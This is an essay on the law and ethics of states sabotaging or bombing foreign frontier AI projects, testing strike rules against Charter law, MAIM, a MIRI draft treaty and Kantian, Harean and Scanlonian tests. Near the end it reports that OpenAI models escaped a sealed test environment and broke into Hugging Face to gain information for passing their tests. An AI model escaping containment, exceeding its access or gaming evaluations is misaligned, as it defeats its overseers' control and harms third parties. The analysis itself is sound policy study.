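# Could any state accept a general rule permitting strikes on dangerous foreign AI projects?

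## What rule would permit strikes on foreign AI projects, and who has proposed one?

A strike permission is a rule that allows a state to sabotage or attack a foreign AI project because the project is dangerous. The targets would be frontier AI projects, meaning efforts to train or run the most capable AI systems of their time. These projects depend on data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, which an attacker could disrupt by corrupting their software, cutting their power or bombing them. International law contains no such rule today, but since 2023 a handful of AI safety researchers and security strategists have either proposed something like it or predicted that states will act as if it existed. A general rule would also apply to the laboratories of every state that endorsed it, so a government that wanted to strike others would have to consider whether it could accept being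 struck itself.

### The law on force between states

Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, a 1945 treaty that nearly every state has joined, forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. One of the Charter's two exceptions is in Chapter VII, which allows the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, to authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision.

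The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that relies on it must report to the Council immediately. An ordinary reading of "armed attack" does not include training an AI model, so anyone who wants to justify a strike on an AI project under Article 51 has to explain why the article applies.

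Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. Those who believe this is lawful usually cite the Caroline affair. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada into New York State, then seized and burned the steamer *Caroline*, which had been supplying Canadian rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its men had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. The Nuremberg tribunal applied Webster's formula in 1946, when it rejected the plea that Germany had invaded Norway only to forestall an Allied landing. Lawyers now use the term "imminence standard" for the requirement that an attack be about to happen.

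That standard separates two kinds of force that politicians often confuse. Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that a state believes is about to happen, as in an air raid on bombers that are fuelling for take-off. Preventive force is used against a threat that is not imminent but may arise later. The usual example is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, which the Security Council condemned as a clear violation of the Charter.

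A strike on an AI training run would nearly always be preventive. The run may last for months, and the resulting model may turn out harmless. Even a dangerous model would not hurt anyone abroad until someone deployed it or lost control of it. A defender of strikes can reply that force may stop being useful long before the harm occurs, so a government that waits until the harm is imminent may act too late. That is an argument for changing Webster's test, because its wording does not cover such an early strike.

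A rule permitting strikes would cover sabotage whether or not it counts as force. Many governments hold that a cyber operation counts as force when its effects resemble those of a physical attack. Malware that wrecked a data centre's cooling system might therefore breach Article 2(4), while malware that quietly spoiled a training run might breach only the weaker rules on sovereignty and non-intervention.

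### Why a government might fear another state's project

One fear is loss of control. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if research overall became only ten times faster than it is now, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and the people in charge might no longer follow what the systems were doing. Hendrycks and his co-authors (Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI) think that a state that starts this process at full speed will probably lose control of it, with consequences beyond its borders.

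Researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but concern about one extends beyond a fringe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. Assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

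The other fear applies if the rival keeps control of its AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might find ways to track nuclear submarines, locate mobile missile launchers or shoot down missiles in flight. Any of these would weaken the other side's ability to answer a nuclear attack, and a state that had all of them might dictate terms to everyone else. Some analysts doubt the advantage would come so easily. Jacob Stokes argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI) would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail. He uses AGI to mean AI at human level on a wide variety of tasks.

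These fears support different rules. A runaway system endangers everyone, including the country that built it, so a government can fear one coming from its own laboratories. A decisive military advantage frightens only those who lack it, and few governments will describe their own lead as a danger.

### From a moratorium to mutual sabotage

The idea of bombing data centres reached a wide public on 29 March 2023, when TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. An open letter had just asked all laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky had not signed it, because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs with no exception for governments or militaries, a register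 of every chip sold, and a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use for training, which would be lowered over the years as training methods improved.

He permits strikes in his passage on enforcement. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, he writes, the members should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". This is plainly a recommendation, and it would let members of an alliance strike when a forbidden cluster is being built.

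Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes, so he added notes over the next two days to answer them. He wrote that he meant conventional strikes, which the allies should carry out even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation. He thought the taboo on the first use of nuclear weapons still made sense. He also wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance, because he blamed unclear intentions for the start of both world wars. He thought the announcement would matter even if the cluster were harmless, because the allies would act on their belief that it was dangerous.

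He conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that an alliance declaring its intent to strike an outsider would be extraordinary. As a precedent he cited Osirak, a strike the Security Council had condemned. He still distinguished violence from the lawful force that backs any statute or treaty, but the Charter puts in doubt whether a treaty can make force lawful against a state that never signed it. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

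In March 2025 Hendrycks and his co-authors arrived at strikes on data centres by asking what rivals would do if one state tried to build superintelligence first, rather than by appealing to a moratorium. Their answer was Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, any state may act against a rival's bid for unilateral dominance through AI, and each state judges for itself when a rival has made one. They write that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

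States escalate in steps, starting with espionage and then covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, then kinetic attacks (attacks with physical weapons) on the data centres themselves, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. The authors think kinetic attacks will probably be unnecessary.

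They also think this is already the case, because data centres are so hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the United States, arguing against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence partly because satellites could easily spot the site and China would not sit idle.

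Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence. Much of the MAIM paper does read that way, but it also advises states to make their escalation ladders known, expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. It dismisses a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and because it expects states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. In setting out MAIM, the paper does not claim that international law permits any of these attacks, and even a correct prediction that states will sabotage one another would not show that they are permitted to.

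The stability of such a standoff is disputed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) describe nearly the same situation, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of loss of control as moderate, and they prefer an internationally coordinated halt.

### A treaty article and a think-tank report

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, have drafted an agreement for such a halt, under a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Yudkowsky's essay left its ceiling unspecified, but the agreement sets numerical limits. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from January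 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the upper limit. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The enforcement measures are export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and finally the disruption of superintelligence projects "if needed".

A MIRI draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes what disruption could involve. Under Article XII, "Protective Actions", any state party may act, alone or with others, if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is conducting or imminently intends to conduct forbidden activities aimed at superintelligence, whether or not that actor is a party to the treaty. The state party may sabotage the work by cyber operations, seize chip clusters, or use military force to destroy hardware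 and disable facilities.

Any action under this power must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the acting state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, asset restrictions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must keep harm to civilians low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves commanders a good deal of discretion. It may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for regime change. It must publish a statement identifying its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that stays within these terms. An Executive Council reviews each action, but only after it has begun.

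The drafters cite Article 51 of the UN Charter as their legal basis and call the actions "pre-emptive", but most of them would be preventive by the Caroline standard, because "imminently" in Article XII describes the start of forbidden research, while Webster was writing about an armed attack. Article XII also applies to states that never joined the treaty. Those states have not waived their protection under Article 2(4) of the Charter, and Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty. The legal basis is stronger for actions against consenting parties, since a state can agree in advance to measures on its own territory.

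In a CNAS report of 27 August 2026, Stokes, a former White House official, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and speculates about what Washington and Beijing would do. He takes no position on whether AGI is coming. He makes nine recommendations to American policymakers, including opening diplomatic channels with China about AI and preparing to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. The recommendation that bears on strikes is to hold a scenario exercise, a kind of war game, on the point at which Washington might step in to keep China from reaching AGI and the means it might use. The report does not propose a treaty, and none of its recommendations is to bomb anything.

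Several headlines gave a different impression. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributed that advice to Stokes, while Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described him as calling for strikes to be considered. The passages TechRadar quotes from the body of the report do not support its headline. Stokes lists sabotage, by infiltration or cyberattack, and thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missiles and bombs "the final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. He describes the target of sabotage as "the leading state's AGI systems", which sounds like a general account of what a lagging state could do. The claim that the United States *should* do it does not appear in the quoted text.

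Still, an exercise on when and how to intervene presupposes that intervention is an option. At an online event about the report, Stokes said that US agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such action. This is advice to prepare for a decision, and it leaves the decision open. Only the United States would act, and the trigger would be China getting close to AGI. The exercise would have to determine how close.

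### What governments have claimed

All four texts come from private authors and institutes. As of early October 2026, no government seems to have publicly claimed a right to strike a foreign AI project because the project is dangerous. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* responded to the CNAS report by condemning talk of force against civilian infrastructure as indistinguishable from terrorism. It warned that the global digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers or chip plants could count as a "strategic threat". Neither the think tank's report nor the newspaper's opinion of it is a legal claim by a state.

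Data centres have already been attacked in war. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes the attacks as part of Iran's retaliation for the American and Israeli attack the month before. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the site in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence operations. That reason would apply equally to a fuel depot and doesn't depend on what an AI system might become.

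### Three versions of the permission

The proposals differ most over who decides that a project is dangerous. MAIM leaves the decision to each rival. Yudkowsky's essay and Article XII tie it to prohibitions that bind members as well as outsiders, though under Article XII each party still judges the evidence for itself before acting. Stokes leaves the threshold to be worked out in the exercise. None of the four requires a common body's approval before a strike, although the Security Council already has the power to authorize one.

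Under the open version of the strike permission, each state decides for itself which foreign AI projects are dangerous enough to strike. Under the criterion version, a state may strike only projects that meet a stated, neutral criterion, such as exceeding a limit on training compute. Under the authorised version, a state may strike only after a common body has found the project dangerous.

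## What does it take for a state to endorse a rule consistently?

Philosophers call a rule universalizable when an agent can accept it for everyone in relevantly similar circumstances, including when the agent is on the receiving end. All three versions of the strike permission share one form:

*For any two states x and y, x may strike y's AI project if condition C holds.*

The three versions of the rule differ only in the condition under which one state may strike an AI project in another. The open version relies on the striking state's own judgement, the criterion version on a stated limit, and the authorised version on a common body's finding. The condition may not name any particular state. Because the rule applies to every state, a government that endorses it also endorses the cases in which its own country is the target.

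A government that endorses the permission can no longer complain that a strike meeting condition C wrongs it. It need not want strikes, and it can still defend its data centres, just as a boxer accepts that the opponent may throw punches and still blocks them. Under some proposals, such as Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty, the parties also promise not to retaliate.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to accept a rule for everyone. People often confuse four different requirements, and a rule can meet one of them but fail another.

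### Treating like cases alike

The weakest demand is that a judgement about one case must extend to every case that is similar in the relevant respects. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral statements invoke universal principles covering all similar cases, according to *Hare, Richard Mervyn (1919–2002)* (Price, 2018). If Washington claims that it may bomb a Chinese data centre because the model in training there could escape human control, it must accept that China may bomb a data centre in Texas where the model is equally risky. Washington can reply that the Texan laboratory has better safeguards, which would make the cases different if true, but it cannot rely merely on the laboratory being American.

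This requirement rules out little besides special pleading, since a government could treat like cases alike under a very harsh rule. Hare therefore added a second requirement, which LeMasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, calls prescriptivity. It holds that a moral judgement has to guide conduct as well as describe it. Someone who sincerely judges that a thing ought to happen is committed to its happening, even when they are the one who suffers.

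### Accepting the rule from every position

Hare uses a debt example in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) to show how the two requirements work together. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C, under a law that lets creditors imprison debtors who don't pay. B would like to have A locked up. But if B says that he *ought* to lock A up because A has not paid, he has to agree that C ought to lock him up too. Few people in B's position can sincerely agree to that, so B has to drop the principle.

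Hare thought B must imagine being in A's place, with A's interests rather than his own, whether or not B really had a creditor. This matters for AI because most countries have no frontier laboratory, so a rule permitting strikes on such laboratories would do them little harm. To pass Hare's test, their governments would have to imagine having one, along with the income and protection they would expect from it.

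Hare admitted that some people would pass his test for disturbing reasons. A fanatic, in his sense, holds an ideal so strongly that he accepts it even when it harms him, like a Nazi who agrees that he should be killed if he turns out to be Jewish. A government that considers runaway AI worse than any injury to itself could likewise accept raids on its own laboratories. Its fear may be far more reasonable than the Nazi's ideal, but Hare's test cannot establish that, because passing it shows only that the government sincerely accepts the rule.

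Hare (1972) later addressed the conduct of war in *Rules of war and moral reasoning*. He argued that five moral theories are equivalent in practice, since they all require universal principles and impartial weighing of consequences. He recommended teaching people fairly general principles and keeping more specific ones for particular cases. Price describes these as two levels of thinking, intuitive and critical.

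On this view, a universal principle can be very specific. "Bomb a foreign data centre if its model will probably escape control within weeks and nothing else can stop it" is much more specific than "Never bomb a foreign research site", but it is still universal because it does not name any state. A cabinet might accept the specific principle on reflection and still have good reason to train its armed forces to follow the general one, since frightened officials may misjudge whether the specific one's conditions are met.

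### Willing the maxim as a law for everyone

Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, tells people to act only on a maxim through which they "can at the same time will that it become a universal law". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "I will do A in circumstances B in order to achieve E". A permission is not a maxim, so to apply Kant's test, a government has to restate it as a policy, such as "we will strike foreign AI projects that we judge dangerous, in order to achieve E", and say what E is.

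Onora O'Neill's *Consistency in Action* (1985) distinguishes Kant's test from Hare's. Hare's test depends on what somebody wants or finds acceptable, and so does Marcus Singer's generalization argument, which is based on what would happen if everyone did the same. Kant's test depends on whether an agent can will a maxim and its universal counterpart together without contradiction. On O'Neill's account, the universal counterpart of "I will do A if B" is "everyone will do A if B", and a person who intends both must also intend adequate means to the end and accept the foreseeable results. Kleingeld's *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* similarly emphasizes the words "at the same time": the agent must be able to will the maxim both as their own and as a universal law simultaneously.

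*Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard 1985) compares three accounts of the contradiction. According to the logical account, a wrong maxim becomes inconceivable when it is made universal. If everyone who needed money falsely promised to repay it, nobody would believe such promises and the practice would die out. This account does not work for violence. Korsgaard calls killing a "natural action", because it depends only on the laws of nature and stays possible however many people do it. The same is true of bombing, so a world in which every state bombs dangerous data centres is conceivable.

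Korsgaard also rejects the teleological account, which looks for a conflict with the natural purpose of an action or instinct, because the agent may not care about that purpose. She defends the practical account, on which a maxim fails if the agent could not achieve its own purpose once everyone used the same means. Her example is a job applicant who considers murdering a more successful rival. If murder were the normal way to get jobs, the murderer would become the next target. Wanting a job includes wanting to be secure in it, so the applicant's purpose would be defeated if everyone murdered to get jobs.

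The same reasoning gives different verdicts on strikes depending on the purpose, E. Suppose a state strikes to keep its lead in AI. If every state dealt with the leader this way, being ahead would invite attack and the lead would be worth much less, so the maxim fails. Now suppose the state strikes to prevent any AI from escaping human control. Other states' strikes could serve that purpose as well as its own, unless they provoke secrecy or a more reckless race. If the strikes worked so well that no dangerous projects remained, no state would have occasion to act on the maxim, but its purpose would have been achieved. Korsgaard answers an old puzzle about charity in the same way. If everyone helped the poor, there might be no poverty left to relieve, but that would fulfil the helper's purpose.

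Korsgaard concedes that Kant's theory is least plausible when other people have already introduced evil into the situation. Kant notoriously refused, for example, to allow a lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Advocates of strikes believe that they face something like the murderer, a foreign project that may kill millions. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, also reports an overwhelming consensus that the formula of universal law fails as a procedure for deciding which acts are permissible. A contradiction is still a reason to distrust a maxim, particularly one that works only because others do not use it, but the absence of a contradiction is not enough to justify a strike.

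### What other people could reject

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) shifts attention from the state that endorses the rule to the people who would live under it. On his view, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. Whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on how the burden it places on them compares with the burdens that the alternatives would place on others.

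In Scanlon's theory, individuals object to a rule on their own behalf, so a government's loss of prestige counts only if it harms somebody. A technician inside the data centre can object to a rule permitting strikes because a strike could kill them. Someone in a distant country who owns no computer can object to a ban on strikes if the ban would leave them to die in an AI catastrophe. Both objections are about death, so comparing them depends partly on how likely each death is and whether another rule could prevent both. When harms are equally serious, Scanlon also allows the number of people harmed to break the tie, which helps the case for strikes if the catastrophe is probable enough.

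Under the open version, people in a weak country could complain that their safety depends on the suspicions of stronger states. They might prefer the authorised version, which lets a common body check the evidence first. Their complaint is weaker if that body would usually act too late. Whether the striking government would accept raids on itself does not matter here, because a government of sincere zealots might pass Hare's test and still impose a risk that others could reasonably reject.

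John Rawls offers another way to correct for power. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), representatives of different peoples choose principles for international relations behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their own people's relative strength or the size of its territory or population. Rawls did not write about AI projects, but in a natural extension, the representatives also would not know whether their people had the world's best AI laboratory or none.

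Such a representative would have reason to fear both a runaway foreign system and a mistaken strike on a harmless project at home. Whether the representatives accepted the rule would depend on how likely each was and how cautious they were. Rawls's principles include a duty of non-intervention and a right to wage war only in self-defence. To permit a preventive strike, he would have to count it as self-defence or change his principles.

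### The unjust enemy

Kant applied the idea of a universal maxim to states in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797). He thought states without a common authority live in a state of nature, in which each judges its own disputes. Section 60 describes the "unjust enemy", a state whose words or deeds reveal a maxim that would make peace among nations impossible if it became a universal rule. His example is a state that breaks public treaties. Kant argues that because such conduct threatens everyone's freedom, other nations may unite to take away the state's power to repeat it, but may not divide its territory among themselves.

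A government that signed a moratorium on superintelligence and then secretly broke it would fit this example well, but one that never signed fits much less well unless its project also reveals a policy that would make peace impossible. The definition can also apply to the state that strikes. If every state announced that it would attack any foreign laboratory it judged dangerous, none could rely on the safety of its research sites, even while at peace with all its neighbours. Kant never considered such a case, but the open version of the rule looks very much like the maxim of an unjust enemy. The authorised version looks less like such a maxim, because states would no longer be judging their own cases.

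In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant also forbade states at war to use assassins or poisoners, or to incite treason on the other side, because these practices destroy the trust that a later peace requires. Recruiting engineers to spoil their own laboratory's training run resembles inciting treason in a way that an openly conducted air raid does not. Under MAIM, states turn to covert sabotage early because it is supposed to be milder than bombing, but on Kant's grounds it might be worse.

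Scholars disagree about how warlike Kant's theory is. Shell argues in *Kant on Just War and 'Unjust Enemies'* (2011) that Kant was less averse to force, including pre-emptive war, than readers usually suppose. Cavallar replies in *Commentary on Susan Meld Shell's 'Kant on Just War and "Unjust Enemies"'* (2011) that this reading turns Kant into a kind of realist and just-war theorist. Santiago Oropeza also denies, in *Kant y el derecho de guerra* (2022), that Kant's concept of the unjust enemy makes him a just-war theorist.

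Peroutka (2024) raises the more practical difficulty that everyone is ready to call an enemy unjust, so the label means little when each state decides for itself who deserves it. Kant came close to saying this, since he thought the phrase "unjust enemy" was redundant in a state of nature, which is already unjust. Section 60 is therefore more useful for examining the policies that states announce, including one's own, than for justifying attacks.

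### Which description counts

All these tests need a description of the act, and any act can be described in many ways. Elizabeth Anscombe made this objection to Kant in 1958. In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill quotes her complaint that his rule is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count" as a relevant description of an act when someone constructs a maxim. A liar can describe a lie as sparing a friend's feelings, and a state can likewise choose a favorable description of a strike.

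Suppose that state A bombs a data centre in state B, where a company has used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model. A's intelligence service believes that the model will help people make biological weapons. In fact it is harmless, so this is a false alarm. At least three rules might seem to cover the raid:

- **"Strike dangerous projects."** If "dangerous" means really dangerous, the rule did not permit the raid. If it means "dangerous in the striker's judgement", it did. Most governments could accept the first reading easily, because they think their own laboratories are safe. The second would expose those laboratories to other governments' mistakes.
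- **"Strike projects that threaten us."** Each state would read "us" as itself. The rule might permit the raid even if the model could never escape control, because a more capable B would threaten A's position. The state with the best AI would find this rule hard to accept, since its lead threatens almost everyone else.
- **"Strike projects above a compute limit."** With the 10^24 FLOP limit in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the rule permits the raid whether or not the model is dangerous. It would also protect a truly dangerous model that took 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

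So the same strike can be permitted or forbidden depending on how it is described, but A is not free to choose whichever description suits it.

O'Neill holds that the maxim is the principle that actually guides the agent, so A cannot substitute a better-sounding one afterwards. Others can test A's stated reason by asking what A would have done if the facts had been different. If A would have left an ally's cluster of the same size alone, or would have bombed B's cluster at a tenth of the size, the compute limit was not its reason. The answers may be uncertain, but A's past conduct and military plans provide evidence.

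The description also has to include a reason. In an example Korsgaard takes from Paul Dietrichson, a mother resolves to kill any baby she bears that weighs under six pounds. Korsgaard objects that the maxim is incomplete, because a baby's weight is not by itself even an apparent reason to kill it. A compute limit is incomplete in the same way. It can justify a strike only if large training runs are dangerous, or if states need a fixed limit that they can check. A government that sets the limit just above its own largest run needs a better reason than its own convenience.

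Even an honest description leaves room for judgement. O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism in ethics*, points out that a principle such as "Pay your debts" limits what people may do without specifying how they must do it. Other governments will also interpret the raid for themselves. A may announce that it enforced a compute limit, while a third state concludes that A bombed a competitor to protect its lead and decides to do the same. A government should therefore consider the rules others could plausibly infer from its conduct, as well as the rule it meant to follow.

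### Whether a state can be inconsistent

A sceptic may object that only people have intentions and make judgements. A state contains ministries that disagree, and a new government may reject what the last one said. On this view, calling a state inconsistent is only a figure of speech.

States have procedures for forming positions, and other states rely on the results. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements that it would stop atmospheric testing in the Pacific were legally binding. The Court did not need to find that French officials all thought alike. If a foreign minister claims that their state has a right to bomb other countries' laboratories but denies those countries the same right, foreign governments can identify the contradiction without knowing what any official privately believes.

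A government can even contradict itself when all its members are consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss this problem in *Group Agency* (2011). Here is a version with three ministers, who vote on whether their laboratory exceeds the compute limit, whether states may strike laboratories that exceed it, and whether other states may strike theirs:

| | Ours exceeds the limit | States may strike those that do | States may strike ours |
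|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Minister 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The positions that win a majority in a cabinet can contradict one another even when each minister's own views are consistent. Clearer thinking by individual ministers won't fix this, so the cabinet needs a procedure for checking its decisions against one another.

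### States that owe each other nothing

Realists in international relations hold that states have no common protector and must put their own survival first. A realist may accept the argument so far and still reject impartiality, on the grounds that a government's duty is to its own citizens and it would betray them by giving a rival's interests equal weight.

Under Hare's argument, a state can avoid contradiction by not claiming that its action is justified. In his story, B can say "I'll lock A up" without saying that he ought to. A state can likewise bomb a laboratory without claiming any right to do so. But then it can't argue that other countries should accept the raid as lawful, and it has no principled complaint when somebody bombs its own laboratories.

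A state also has to consider that others may imitate it. In 416 BC the Athenians demanded the surrender of Melos, a small island, and refused to discuss justice. According to Thucydides, the Melians replied that Athens had its own interest in preserving some standard of fair treatment, because it would face terrible vengeance if it ever fell. Athens took the island anyway, killed the men, and enslaved the women and children. When the Athenians lost their fleet in 405 BC, Xenophon writes, they feared that they would suffer what they had done to the Melians. Sparta spared them, but they could not have counted on that.

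A purely self-interested state can put the problem as a simple inequality. Let *g* be the value of holding the permission itself, after subtracting costs such as retaliation for its strikes. Let *h* be its loss if rivals hold the permission too, and let *q* be the amount by which its own adoption raises the probability that they will. It gains from adopting the permission only if

*g* > *q* × *h*.

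For example, if *g* is 10 and *h* is 40, a state gains from adopting the rule only if *q* is below a quarter. These numbers are invented, and a real government would have trouble estimating any of the three quantities, but the example shows where realists might disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage one another anyway, which would make *q* small. If they are wrong, and states would hold back until somebody set an example, *q* could be large. The loss *h* also tends to grow as a country builds more data centres, so a leader in AI has more to fear from imitation than a country that has none. A state that could defend its laboratories would have a smaller *h*. The wording of the permission also matters, because a state can keep its projects below a stated limit but cannot control what a rival suspects.

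This calculation gives a selfish state some reason to prefer rules that it could live under, but it does not make the state impartial. If an island country has no missiles and no hackers, *h* never includes its people's losses, however badly a strike might hurt them. The moral tests include those losses, so they can give a different answer.

| Test | What it requires of the strike permission | What would count as failing |
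|---|---|---|
| Like cases alike | The same verdict on every project with the same relevant features | A government condemns a rival's project for a risk that it excuses at home |
| Hare | The government accepts the permission from the position of every state affected, with that state's interests | It would reject the permission if it were the target |
| Kant, on Korsgaard's account | Strikes still achieve their purpose when every state uses them for that purpose | General use defeats the purpose, such as keeping a lead |
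| Kant's unjust enemy | Lasting peace remains possible if every state holds the announced maxim | General adoption would leave every state permanently insecure |
| Scanlon | Nobody affected could reasonably reject the permission, given the alternatives | Someone bears a serious burden that a workable alternative would remove without burdening others as badly |
| Rawls, extended to AI | Representatives would choose it without knowing their people's strength or position in AI | It appeals only to those who know that their people will be strong |
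| Self-interest | The gains from holding it exceed the expected losses from imitation | *q* × *h* is greater than *g* |

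## Could a government accept strikes on its own laboratories?

In the reversed case, the state that endorses a strike permission is the one whose laboratories are attacked. Under Hare's theory, governments should imagine this even if they have no laboratories. The United States and China would not have to imagine much, because both have developers who would meet the proposed conditions for a strike. American developers would probably rank first on several of those conditions.

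### Whose laboratories a neutral criterion would catch

A limit on training compute is the simplest criterion to apply. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which would cover training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's, at about 4 × 10^24, and gpt-oss-120B's, at about 5 × 10^24. The American company OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in 2025 for anyone to download. The proposed agreement would leave existing models in use and stop only new runs above the limit. So if Washington endorses strikes on a Chinese data centre training a successor to DeepSeek-R1, it has to accept strikes on an American one training a successor to gpt-oss-120B.

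The attack would have to come during training, because anyone with a copy of the finished model could run it somewhere else. At a steady pace, a run the size of gpt-oss-120B's would cross the limit a fifth of the way through, and one the size of DeepSeek-R1's would cross it a quarter of the way through. Until then, an attacker could only estimate how long the run would last.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. A low limit also happens to catch developers in both countries. If the limit were 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the American model would be over it and the Chinese one under it, assuming the estimates are right. They may not be, because developers publish so little that Scher and colleagues are confident of the figures for only some models.

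Other criteria apply more clearly to the United States. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a defence of MAIM against its critics, suggests that states draw a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research by AI systems. Today's laboratories, where AI assists human researchers, would not cross that line. But Hendrycks and Khoja believe that most frontier companies plan to cross it, and the two executives they quote in support, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, both run American companies.

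If the rule permitted strikes on any laboratory trying to build AGI, American laboratories would qualify more clearly than Chinese ones. In the CNAS report, Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so.

A government that mainly fears runaway AI might prefer to wait for evidence that a developer has lost control. Such evidence appeared in July 2026. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from OpenAI's sealed test environment through a flaw they had found. They then broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them pass the tests. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. A rule permitting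 strikes on any laboratory whose AI had escaped and attacked an outsider would have applied to OpenAI.

An American official could object that the intruders did no catastrophic harm, that the victim stopped them, and that bombing OpenAI afterwards would have punished the company without preventing anything. These are good reasons for a narrower rule, perhaps one that applies only while an AI is still loose and threatening lives. But the official would then have to excuse a Chinese laboratory after a similar accident. Washington couldn't consistently treat a Chinese break-in as proof that the whole project was unsafe and an American one as a bug that the company has fixed.

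TechRadar goes further and claims that only American companies have developed models that frequently escape testing and attack third parties. At most, this is true of the incidents companies have disclosed. OpenAI announced its break-in, but another laboratory might have kept a similar incident secret. A criterion that relies on public reports would therefore expose honest laboratories to strikes while sparing secretive ones.

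Nationality would be a poor substitute for any of these criteria. To analyse the attack, Hugging Face needed to submit malicious code, but the safeguards on the American models it tried blocked the code. It used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead. Sherman concludes that officials should stop classifying AI models as safe or dangerous by country of origin.

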